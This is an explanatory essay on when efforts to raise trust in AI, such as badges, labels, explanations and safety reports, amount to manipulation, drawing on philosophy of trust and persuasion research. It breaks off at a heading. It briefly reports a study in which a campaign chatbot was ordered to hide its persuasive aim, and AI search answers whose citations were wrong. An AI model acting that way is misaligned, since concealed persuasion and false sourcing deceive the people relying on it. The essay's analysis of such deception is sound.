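# When efforts to build public trust in AI become manipulation

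## What separates earned trust in AI from manufactured trust?

Trust in AI is people's willingness to depend on an AI system, or the company behind it, when they cannot be sure how it will behave. A trust-building intervention is anything an organisation does to increase that willingness. Four types are common. A certification mark is a badge for products that a third party has found to meet a standard. A content label is a notice that someone made or altered a text, image, sound or video with AI. An explanation interface shows users reasons for a system's output. A published safety report, often called a system card by AI labs, describes the tests a lab ran on a model, the risks it found and the safeguards it added.

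Suppose a company sells software that screens job applicants. It can put a badge on its website, print a reason beside each applicant's score and publish its test results. An employer who sees all this may well buy the software, but whether they should depends on how well it picks out suitable people and how fairly it treats applicants. Some trust-building measures help the employer find that out, while others would make the software look just as good even if it were useless.

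Vendors want trust to rise because distrustful customers do not buy the product, or buy it and do not use it. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) reports an argument that the main barrier to adopting AI software engineers is a lack of trust among the developers who would work with them. Governments also want adoption, and they want the public to accept their own use of AI. When the White House (2025) announced new rules on how federal agencies use and buy AI, officials promised both faster adoption and rising public trust. Wanting customers or public acceptance is not sinister, but higher trust serves both aims whether or not the system deserves it. According to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), researchers who study how people use computers first valued raising trust because it encouraged people to take up new technology, and they now also have to deal with people who rely on it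 too much. Mitja Kara, writing for an institute at the Technical University of Munich, warns that trustworthiness can be reduced to a checklist or a branding tool.

### Trust that depends on the system

*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) repeats the usual definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions under uncertainty. An employer who uses software to screen applicants is vulnerable in this sense, since the software may reject the best one. A system or company is trustworthy if it does what people rely on it to do. Reliance requires less than trust. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, in which relying on something to act in a certain way means acting on the supposition that it will. A recruiter can distrust a screening tool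 and still rely on it because head office has paid for it.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021), which researchers still use to distinguish deserved from undeserved trust in AI, argues that people always trust a system to do something in particular. The paper calls this a contract, which may be explicit or merely understood. A person trusts a model when she perceives it as able to keep the contract and accepts vulnerability to what it does. If she sees no risk, there is no trust. The contract might concern accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of racial groups, and a system can keep one and break another, so the question "Do you trust this tool?" has no single answer. For example, a screening tool could predict job performance well for the kinds of applicant common in its training data and badly for everyone else.

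On this account, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If changing the system's ability to keep its contract would change the person's trust, that trust is warranted; otherwise it is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a polished interface. Polish and accuracy tend to go together because a well-funded project can afford both, but polish does not make predictions accurate. Someone who trusts the model because of its interface would go on trusting it even if its predictions became inaccurate.

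Trust in a good system can therefore still be unwarranted. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a patient who trusts a sound medical system merely because it is convenient to use. The patient comes to no harm, but the same habit will sooner or later lead them to trust a convenient system that is dangerous.

The test also suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, change how trustworthy the system is, and measure trust again. They could handicap the system, improve it or replace it with an oracle that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. With the hiring tool, a researcher could let recruiters use it for some weeks, swap in a version that scores applicants at random, and see whether they noticed. The recruiters would need something at stake because, as Jacovi and colleagues point out, asking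 people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

They describe two routes by which trustworthiness can produce trust. For intrinsic trust, the user has to understand how the system actually reaches its decisions, and that process has to match her own idea of how such decisions should be made. A recruiter might gain this kind of trust on learning that the tool weighs relevant experience and ignores postcodes. She gains none if the explanation is readable but false, or if she has no view about what good reasoning would look like. Extrinsic trust rests on evidence of the system's behaviour, such as a track record, results on a test set or an expert's opinion. Here the user is trusting the evaluation, so the evaluation has to be sound as well. Ideally, only a system able to keep the contract could pass. A badge for passing a test that any tool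 would pass gives the user no reason to trust the tool, even if the certifier is honest. Explanation interfaces attempt the first route, while certification marks and safety reports mostly attempt the second.

Manufactured trust is trust that someone builds by means that do not depend on whether the AI is trustworthy. Theories of manipulation differ on whether building trust this way is also manipulative.

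Jacovi and colleagues' account leaves out trust in the developer, which they class as an indirect form of trust between people. They say that whether such trust is warranted is ill-defined in their terms. This gap matters because people who rely on a certification mark or a safety report have to believe the certifier or the lab behind it. An older discussion of trust in institutions is more useful for that kind of trust.

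### Why more trust is the wrong target

In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill challenged the common view that audits exist to increase trust. She argued that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if she places it well, though misplaced trust can be quite valuable to people who set out to deceive others. For O'Neill, the practical aim is "placing trust in the trustworthy, refusing it to the untrustworthy". Her examples of failure are investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions and parents who wrongly mistrusted the MMR vaccine, exposing their children to measles.

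In a TEDx talk cited in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill called the whole aim of having more trust misconceived. She had little patience with polls, which record attitudes to whole professions that may not be based on evidence. In a 2007 survey, for example, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. Someone who trusts doctors in general may still reasonably distrust the one who treated her badly. It is much harder to find out who is trustworthy than who is trusted, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide it.

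A hypothetical example shows how much the two aims can differ. Of 100 hiring tools, 50 deserve trust and 50 do not, and people initially trust 20 in each group. Interventions A and B then change these numbers as follows.

| | Trusted, of the 50 deserving | Trusted, of the 50 undeserving | Total trusted | Tools people judge correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| After A | 35 | 5 | 40 | 80 |
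| After B | 35 | 35 | 70 | 50 |

A helps an employer choose a tool and B does not, although a survey of average trust would show no change after A and a rise of three quarters after B. At the start, half of the trusted tools were good, so knowing that people trusted a tool did not help the employer judge it. After A, 35 of the 40 trusted tools are good. After B, 35 of 70 are good, which is still half. A improved discrimination, which is how well people's trust separates the tools that deserve it from those that do not. One simple measure is the share of good tools people trust minus the share of bad tools they trust. It rises from zero to 60 percentage points under A and stays at zero under B.

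B might be worthwhile if passing over a good tool did far more harm than using a bad one, since it brings 15 more good tools into use along with 15 more bad ones. It would also look better if most tools were good. If 90 of the 100 deserved trust, raising trust in all of them from 40% to 70% would add 27 good tools and only three bad ones. But in that case, somebody could simply tell people that most tools are good. The gain would also vanish as bad tools came onto the market, because nothing in B would help people identify them.

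Buyers can tell good AI tools from bad ones even when their trust isn't warranted. If only well-funded vendors can afford a polished interface, and they also make the accurate tools, then buyers who go by polish will choose fairly well. Their trust still fails the causal test because it comes from the polish and not the accuracy, and they will choose badly once vendors of inaccurate tools polish their interfaces too. Trust can also pass the causal test without separating good tools from bad ones reliably. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) observes that a causal link does not fix the right level of trust. Recruiters whose confidence drops from 95% to 90% when their tool starts scoring at random have shown some warranted trust, but they still trust the tool far too much.

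A more basic worry is that the table assumes somebody knows which 50 tools are the good ones. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that matching trust to trustworthiness presupposes an oracle that can judge whether the AI's outputs are correct. That assumption suits well-defined problems, but in many real decisions people do not know all the options or have not settled what they want. This is often true of hiring, where employers seldom learn how the applicants they rejected would have done, and two managers may disagree about what a good hire is. The objection is strong against a broad contract such as "finds the best people", but much weaker against a narrow one such as "gives the same CV the same score under a different name", which anyone with access to the tool can check.

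### Distrust, and the decision to stop checking

At the start of the example, people were passing over 30 good tools, which is also a failure. Jacovi and colleagues, following earlier work on automation, say that trust that exceeds a system's trustworthiness leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it leads to disuse. Both happen at once. *I Don't Know* (2026) describes many users who assume that whatever an AI system tells them is true, and another large group too sceptical to use one. A campaign that only frightened employers away from hiring software would be the reverse of intervention B, because it would lower trust in good and bad tools equally.

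Distrust is useful when it responds to a real defect in the system. A recruiter who knows that her tool handles career breaks badly can read those applications herself and leave the rest to the tool. According to Jacovi and colleagues, an imperfect system can be useful only if people distrust it in this way.

Her behaviour suggests a different view of trust, as a willingness to stop checking. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, compares walking on firm ground with crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes. The walker relies on the ground in both places, but she trusts it only where it is firm, because there she stops thinking about it. People have limited time and attention, so they have to take this attitude towards many things. Ferrario and Loi use a similar idea in their account of medical AI, where trust in the full sense combines a belief that the system is trustworthy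 with reliance on it without monitoring. Either can exist without the other. A careful physician may believe a system works and still review its output, while a naive enthusiast stops reviewing because the interface is easy to use. The two could easily get the same score on a questionnaire.

Trust saves people the effort of checking, but someone who has stopped checking no longer collects the evidence that would show her trust to be misplaced. A recruiter may have good reasons to trust a screening tool and keep trusting it after an update has made it unreliable. *Caveat Usor* (2023) recommends pairing trust with vigilance, meaning a readiness to start questioning again when signs of malfunction appear. This takes less effort than constantly looking for such signs, but some of them must still reach the user. If a badge persuades a recruiter to stop reading rejected applications, she loses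 her best chance of discovering that the badge was wrong.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to talk about trusting AI at all. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that people can rely on objects but can trust only other people, and that the sign of trust is the possibility of betrayal. If you set your watch by a neighbour who happens to walk past at the same time every day, you cannot complain when the neighbour stays at home, though you could if the neighbour had promised to knock. Zanotti and colleagues describe how others have built on this idea to argue that AI systems cannot be trustworthy, because a trustworthy thing must have the right motives, show goodwill or honour moral obligations, and AI systems do none of these. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on trustworthy AI, called the group's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense".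 Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, adds the practical objection that talk of trusting AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

There are several replies to the view that only people can be trusted. Nguyen points out that climbers naturally speak of trusting a rope, and feel something sharper than disappointment when it fails. Zanotti and colleagues accept that trust in AI differs from trust in people, but would keep both notions because both involve reliability, something more than reliability, and a vulnerable person taking a risk. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) raises a problem that objectors tend to overlook. If only people can be trusted, it becomes hard to say that anyone distrusts a machine, even though such distrust is sometimes warranted.

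We don't need to settle this dispute, because the problem can be stated without the word "trust". If we say instead that employers rely on 20 of the 50 reliable tools and 20 of the 50 unreliable ones, every figure in the table stays the same. Ryan accepts that AI systems can be more or less competent and that people are vulnerable to them, and the arithmetic depends only on those two points. His complaint about responsibility still matters, though, because vendors, certifiers and labs have motives and obligations, and they can betray someone. An employer who buys a hiring tool because of its badge relies on the software and trusts the people who awarded the badge, and either can fail without the other.

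## When does raising people's trust count as manipulation?

Manipulation is influence that works by getting around a person's judgment or misusing it. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. It overlaps with deception, which means causing a false belief through a false statement or a true but misleading one. But some manipulation involves no false belief, as when a parent makes a daughter feel guilty enough to cancel a trip without misleading her. Philosophers agree on little beyond this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several competing theories, along with philosophers who doubt that any definition will cover every case.

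Three versions of a hiring tool's badge help to show where the theories differ. Each has the words "Independently tested for fairness".

- The false badge is a lie, because nobody tested the tool.
- The over-read badge is true. An outside laboratory confirmed that the tool gives the same CV the same score under different names. But the vendor chose the badge because its market research showed that employers read far more into it, and assume that the tool is fair in every respect and good at picking people.
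- The unchecked badge rests on the same test. Its makers sincerely want to inform employers, but they never found out what employers take it to mean.

### Bypassing reason

One old idea is that manipulation bypasses reason altogether. If a subliminal message could make people buy a drink without thinking, nearly everyone would call that manipulation. But hardly any everyday manipulation works this way. Someone who exaggerates the advantages of a choice gives the other person something to think about, and so does someone who nags. On this strict view, none of the three badges is manipulative, because an employer who reads one and concludes that the tool is safe to buy is reasoning, even when the badge is a lie.

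A looser definition, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may affect smokers who learn nothing new from them, and people who dress up for a job interview. A good suit is very little evidence of what an applicant is like on an ordinary day, but it would be odd to call wearing one manipulation. Under the looser definition, any vendor that hired a graphic designer to draw its badge would also count as manipulating people.

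Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation fits badges better. He argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons, rather than switching it off, so that the target's own deliberation produces the result the manipulator wants. When employers read too much into a vendor's badge, the sale depends on them inferring from "tested for fairness" that the tool is good.

### Tricking people into a mistake

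Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argues that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if she gives too much of it to something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by filling him with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion.

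The vendors behind the false badge and the over-read badge also count as manipulators. The second vendor states nothing false but wants employers to believe something false. The standard for attention covers more than deception. Suppose an employer understands exactly what the laboratory tested, but the badge still keeps her thinking about names when she should be asking whether the tool can predict job performance. If the vendor put the badge there to distract her, Noggle would still count it as manipulation, even though she believes nothing false. The makers of the unchecked badge are not trying to mislead or distract employers, so they are not manipulating them.

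Supporters of this approach disagree about whether "faulty" means faulty in the influencer's view or faulty in fact. On the first reading, a vendor that sincerely believes its tool is excellent does not manipulate buyers by using a weak test to convince them, because it thinks the belief it spreads is true. Claudia Mills's version would still count this as manipulation if the vendor knows that the test does not show what buyers think it shows. On her account, a manipulator offers reasons that he knows to be bad as though they were good.

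Pressure is harder to explain with the trickery account. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient takes a drug because her doctor has made clear that he will be upset if she refuses. They call this manipulation, although the patient may fully understand her situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle has more recently answered that manipulative pressure also works through a mistake, because the target gives in against her own better judgment. But a patient who decides that her doctor's goodwill is worth keeping may not be making a mistake.

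### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Influence is covert if she is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by the same three writers, begins with reports that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure", and that Uber had explored ways to influence its drivers' behaviour. A teenager can see such an advertisement but cannot see why it reached her at that moment.

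An openly displayed badge can manipulate in the same way. The employer sees the badge and knows that the vendor wants her money, but she does not know that the vendor chose this badge because people like her misread it. The case is harder to judge if the vendor links to the laboratory's report, because employers could then easily find out what the test covered. The influence is then arguably no longer hidden, even if nobody clicks the link and sales stay the same. Disclosure of this kind may achieve little. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, cites research in which telling people that an advertisement was personalised did not significantly change their decisions.

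Manipulation can also be done openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. In another, from Moti Gorin, a man is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without hiding his aim, until she relapses. Klenk also thinks that the view that manipulation must be hidden puts responsibility in the wrong place. If people can undo manipulation by noticing it, the obvious remedy is to train victims to notice it, but Klenk thinks the remedy should be to restrain the manipulators.

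### Indifference to reasons

Gorin proposes that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The manipulator may leave the target's rationality intact, but he does not make his influence depend on whether she has good reason to do what he wants. Klenk drops the word "deliberately". In his view, influence is manipulative if the influencer aims to be effective and does not choose the method in order to show people their reasons. One of his examples is a politician who puts foreign-looking people in an advertisement because the picture will stir up racial hatred, not because it helps voters decide how to vote. Klenk used to call this attitude carelessness. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he changed the term to indifference because "careless" suggested lazy people, while many manipulators plan carefully.

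For Klenk, whether disclosure is manipulative depends on why an organisation chose a particular method, which can differ from why it decided to disclose anything. A company might decide to explain its algorithm because it thinks this is right, and then have to choose between text and video. It manipulates people if it chooses video to make itself popular, but not if it chooses video because people learn more from it.

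On this view, the over-read badge is clearly manipulative, with or without a link to the report, because the vendor chose it for its effect on sales. The unchecked badge is harder to classify. Klenk holds that a sincere attempt to reveal reasons is not manipulative even if it fails, but he tentatively suggests that the wish to inform must be robust enough to shape the choice of method across a range of circumstances. It would therefore help to know what the makers would do if they learned that employers misread their badge. They made an honest error if they would redesign it, but if they would keep it because it sells, their sincerity had little to do with the choice.

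Klenk's definition seems too broad. He counts compliance with regulation among the motives that can make disclosure manipulative, so a vendor that published a clear, accurate and useful test report could be manipulating the readers it informed if it chose the format only to satisfy a regulator. Klenk accepts that transparency aimed at something other than revealing reasons is manipulation even when it happens to reveal them, and he compares it to a deceiver who accidentally makes someone believe the truth. The comparison is not very convincing, because the deceiver, unlike the vendor, was trying to mislead someone. A company's motive can also be hard to identify. The engineer who ran the test, the lawyer who approved the wording and the marketing manager who put the badge at the top of the page may have had different motives, and Klenk doesn't say whose should count.

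| Account | False badge | Over-read badge | Unchecked badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (strict version) | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Trickery (Noggle) | Manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Manipulation, if buyers could not easily discover the lie | Manipulation, if buyers could not easily discover how it works | Probably not, since nobody is targeting a weakness |
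| Indifference (Klenk) | Manipulation | Manipulation | Depends on whether the makers would correct it |

### Does a manipulator have to mean it?

Whether the unchecked badge counts as manipulation depends on the theory, because the theories require different states of mind. Marcia Baron doesn't require an intention to mislead. She thinks it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it, even if you are unaware of having that aim. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan is trying to make them feel guilty, although she has no conscious intention of doing so. Anyone who thinks manipulation must be conscious can deny that Joan is manipulating her relatives.

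Suppose the hiring vendor's website tests 20 badges and automatically keeps the one that sells the most licences. The winner may well be the badge that employers misread most badly, though nobody at the company intended this or even knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible responses to such systems: manipulation needs no intention, the systems do not manipulate, they manipulate only in a looser sense, or the manipulation traces back to designers who took too little care to prevent it. The last response seems right for the badge, because the vendor chose to reward sales without measuring employers' understanding, when it could have measured both.

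The dispute often doesn't need to be settled. An employer who buys a bad tool because she misread a badge is just as badly off whether the vendor planned her mistake, ignored the risk of it or never imagined it. Intent matters more when somebody has to decide whom to blame or punish. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that worries people and asking whether it really is a problem.

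A good product does not by itself make manipulation acceptable. Most philosophers think manipulation is usually wrong, but that something else, such as the need to save lives, can outweigh or cancel the wrong. Few would say it is wrong only when it harms the target. A vendor that tricked employers into buying an excellent tool would have benefited them in one respect, but it would still have treated their reasoning, in Mills's image, as a set of levers.

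### Clarity as a signal to stop

These theories describe what a manipulator does, but they explain less about why sensible people fall for it. Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, offers an explanation that fits the view of trust as a willingness to stop checking. People who cannot check everything need a quick way to judge when they have thought enough. They treat feeling confused as a signal to keep going and feeling clear as a signal that they can stop. The feeling of clarity often accompanies real understanding, but either can occur without the other.

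Someone who can make people feel that they understand something when they don't can therefore end their inquiry before they find the flaws. Nguyen works out how this might be done by asking what real understanding is like. People who understand something can easily sort new cases, see connections, and come up with explanations and pass them on. A manipulator tries to give people the feeling of doing all this, and has an advantage over an honest teacher because the manipulator's material doesn't have to be accurate. Nguyen's two main examples are conspiracy theories, which can explain any event, and bureaucratic measures such as the Human Development Index, which sums up a country's quality of life in one number.

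A hiring tool that scores applicants out of 100 has a similar appeal. A recruiter with 200 applications can rank everyone in seconds and defend the ranking to her manager, and a score of 87 does not prompt her to ask what the tool measured. Nguyen thinks people who respond this way are using a reasonable shortcut that others can exploit, rather than being stupid or lazy. He describes the claim that clarity ends inquiry as a plausible hypothesis, supported mainly by the range of observations it would explain.

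A simple measure can have a seductive effect without anyone intending it. Nguyen draws an analogy to a superb pastry shop, which is a hostile environment for someone trying to eat well even though the baker means no harm. Institutions often adopt simple measures for good reasons, such as handling large amounts of data or making officials accountable. If a measure then spreads because people find it satisfying, Nguyen would say that the seductive effect has become part of its function. Unchecked badges could spread this way if vendors who display them sell more software and other vendors start displaying them too.

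### Can openness manipulate?

Hao Wang argued in *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) that disclosing how an algorithm works can itself manipulate people, even though transparency is the usual remedy for hidden influence. His main example is the FICO credit score, which over 90% of American lenders use. The categories of data behind the score are public, so consumers know that paying bills on time will raise it. As Klenk reconstructs the argument, people start following the rules because they benefit from doing so. They then come to see the rules as natural and the score as scientific, and stop asking whether it is arbitrary or unfair. Lenders gain disciplined customers whom they can charge interest at little risk of default. Wang concludes that the disclosure exploits people's vulnerabilities for the benefit of the more powerful party.

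A vendor might tell job applicants that its hiring tool favours unbroken employment. Applicants would tidy up their CVs and advise friends to do the same. After a while, few might ask why someone who spent two years caring for a parent should lose points for it.

Klenk objects that following norms is an ordinary human trait, and that Wang does not explain why it should count as a vulnerability. He adds that if the scoring is unfair, it was unfair before anyone disclosed it. He also finds it hard to believe that people would be better off knowing nothing about how lenders score them. These are good objections to the claim that disclosure is inherently manipulative, but disclosure might still sometimes keep an unfair system going by making it look inevitable. That is an empirical question, and Klenk says the evidence is missing. He also thinks the indifference view can save Wang's conclusion.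 On that view, the disclosure is manipulative if FICO's owners chose what to publish to make people approve of the score and did not care whether it helped them think about credit.

Critics also point out that nobody can reflect on every rule they follow. Wang agrees, but replies that people should be able to reflect when they want to, and that society as a whole should protect this ability. He adds that companies can use selective openness to soothe the public and regulators, and so avoid stricter rules. The audience for a disclosure therefore matters. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) distinguishes disclosure to regulators, who get access to a system's design, training data and outcomes, from disclosure to the people the system evaluates. Wang's argument about norms applies mainly to those people. A regulator who sees the hiring tool's results for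 thousands of applicants has no reason to adopt its standards and is much better placed to challenge them.

### Every message has to take some form

A badge designer might object that all of this makes communication impossible, because every message has a form and the form affects people. A surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and some evidence suggests that more patients choose the operation when they hear the survival rate. Even a surgeon who gives both figures has to put one first. If such influence is unavoidable, it seems unfair to call it manipulation.

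The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and cannot avoid bumping into other passengers. He uses this as cover to shove a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse the shove. Similarly, the fact that a vendor has to choose some wording for its badge does not excuse choosing the wording that employers are most likely to misunderstand.

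The objection is stronger when applied to simplification. A 90-page test report that no employer reads helps nobody, and if Nguyen is right that people have to ration their attention, they need short, clear summaries. Klenk agrees that raw disclosure may not be enough, and that an honest communicator may have to learn much about how the audience thinks. So studying employers' psychology is not a sign of manipulation. A vendor could use the same market research to replace "Independently tested for fairness" with "Gives the same CV the same score under different names". The new badge is still a simplification, but it states what the laboratory found without implying more.

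### Four working questions

None of these theories gives a definition that everyone accepts, but together they suggest four questions to ask about any attempt to raise trust in AI. These questions are not a settled test. Someone could fail one innocently, or pass all four and still be manipulating people.

1. Would trust fall if the system were worse? This is the test for warranted trust, and it also reflects Gorin's concern with influence that fails to track reasons. A dishonest vendor could put the false badge on any tool at all. An honest laboratory would withdraw the over-read badge if the tool began to treat names differently, but not if its predictions of job performance became worthless.
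2. What was left out? A vendor can mislead people with true statements by choosing which ones to make. The badge is silent about age, disability and accuracy, and about who paid for the test.
3. Can anyone check? Few employers have the time or skill to test a hiring tool, but they benefit if a regulator, a researcher or a journalist can get at the tool and the test results.
4. Would the effect survive if the audience knew how it worked? Suppose employers learned what the laboratory tested and why the vendor chose the badge. If they then lost interest in it, the badge had depended on their not knowing. If they did not, that counts in the vendor's favour but does not clear it, because a guilt trip can work on people who know exactly what is going on.

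## What makes people trust a message whatever the evidence behind it?

In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, in which people can form an attitude by two routes. On the central route, they think through a message's arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as who is speaking, how long the message is and how polished it looks. An employer who sees "Independently tested for fairness" on a vendor's website follows the central route if she asks what the test involved, and the peripheral route if she takes the badge as a good sign and reads on. People do more elaboration, or thinking about the arguments, when they care about the outcome and have the time and knowledge to think. Most judgments involve some of both routes.

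Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the idea in 1981 with a proposal to make students pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. They varied whether the arguments were strong or weak, whether the author was a high school class or a commission led by a Princeton professor, and whether the exam would start the next year or in ten years. Students who expected to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have left by then responded mainly to the author. In a later experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, students with nothing at stake agreed more after reading nine arguments than after reading three, even when the arguments were weak.

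Some related findings have been harder to reproduce. Many Labs 3, a 2016 project that repeated ten psychology experiments at many universities, did not find that people who enjoy thinking are more sensitive to the quality of arguments. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) found this effect after changing the procedure.

An employer choosing a hiring tool has plenty at stake, so the model predicts that she will want to think carefully. But her ability to judge the tool is limited because she cannot see how the vendor built it. Even if she reads the vendor's technical paper closely, she may still depend on figures she cannot check. Careful reading helps her catch bad reasoning but not false premises, and when she runs out of things she can judge, she has to rely on cues.

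References are one cue that makes people trust a message. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports an experiment in which 4,927 people judged answers from an AI search engine. Adding links and citations raised their trust in the answers, even when the links were wrong. It usually makes sense to trust a writer who gives sources, since most people have read what they cite, but an AI system can produce a citation without having read the source. Explanations may also raise trust even when they contain no information.

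### Telling people what an AI wants

A short introduction can change how trustworthy an AI system seems. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues asked 310 people to spend about half an hour with a mental health chatbot and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend (*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, 2023). The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about its users, another that it had no motives and a third that it would try to deceive them. About half the participants talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

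The 160 people who used GPT-3 then rated its trustworthiness from 1 to 7. The average was 5.13 in the group that expected a caring chatbot, 4.59 in the group that expected one without motives and 3.81 in the group that expected a manipulative one. The first group also rated its mental health advice more highly. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told that the chatbot was caring believed it, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative did.

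Some of the difference in ratings among the GPT-3 users may reflect what the chatbot wrote to them. They all used the same system, but people who thought it was caring wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly.

The introductions had no detectable effect on trust among the 150 people who used ELIZA. They rated its trustworthiness at about 2 out of 7 and complained that it repeated itself and made no sense. A favorable introduction could raise trust in a plausible chatbot, but not in an obviously bad one. A hiring tool is like the GPT-3 chatbot because a score of 87 looks equally plausible whether the tool is good or useless.

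### Admitting a weakness

A vendor can also gain trust by criticising itself. A one-sided message gives only the case for something, while a two-sided message also includes the case against it. *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, a psychology blog post, reports that in 1999 Daniel O'Keefe pooled 107 studies comparing the two, with 20,111 participants in total. The results depended on whether the message included an answer to the objection and whether it was an advertisement.

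| Two-sided message, compared with a one-sided one | Credibility | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Not an advertisement, objection answered | Higher | Higher |
| Not an advertisement, objection left unanswered | No clear difference | Lower |
| Advertisement, objection answered (few studies) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Advertisement, objection left unanswered | Higher | No clear difference |

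Techniques for making a message more persuasive are likely to have only small effects. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of choices such as whether to present one side or both and whether to tell a story. They found small average effects that persuaders could not count on. More recently, *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* reports that corrections of health misinformation did slightly better when they acknowledged and rebutted a counterargument.

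Still, candour can work as a cue. Suppose the vendor writes, "Our tool struggles with handwritten CVs, so we send those to a human." This is true, and admitting it does the vendor almost no harm because hardly anyone submits a handwritten CV. Readers may nevertheless conclude that such an honest company would have mentioned anything serious. The vendor could print the same sentence about a tool that predicts job performance no better than chance, so trust based on it fails the causal test for warranted trust. An admission is better evidence when the company would rather not have made it and outsiders can check it, as with the tool's error rate for applicants with career breaks. Readers have to draw the same distinction when an AI lab admits its failures.

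### Disclosing a motive

Suppose an AI vendor reveals that it paid for its fairness test. Readers ought to trust the result a little less, and many disclosure rules in medicine and finance assume that they will. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed how disclosure can backfire. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if their conflict of interest stayed secret, and about $24 if they knew it would be disclosed. Guesser discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues thought that disclosure made advisers feel free to exaggerate, and also gave them a reason to, since they expected guessers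 to discount their advice.

Other researchers have not always found this. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) gave the result of their experiment in the paper's title, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*.

The closest evidence about AI suggests the opposite. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. With no disclosure, the conversation moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made no difference (13.1 points). Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. Views moved by 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

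These results are more consistent than they seem. In the coin experiment, disclosure did harm because the advisers responded to it by exaggerating more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot could not respond, because it had no information about what each person had seen. But if a vendor knows that buyers will trust a test less because it paid for it, it can respond by commissioning a more flattering test.

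The content of a disclosure also matters. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied conversations in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made a more damaging disclosure. They told people that somebody had ordered the chatbot to conceal its purpose, and they cannot say which part of the disclosure caused its effect.

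Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not compare accurate arguments with inaccurate ones, so the halved effect is not evidence that people's judgment improved. Participants may have discounted both kinds equally. After the disclosure, participants also thought worse of the campaign and supported stronger penalties against it. A company that expects this reaction has a reason to reveal as little as the law allows.

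### Saying how sure you are

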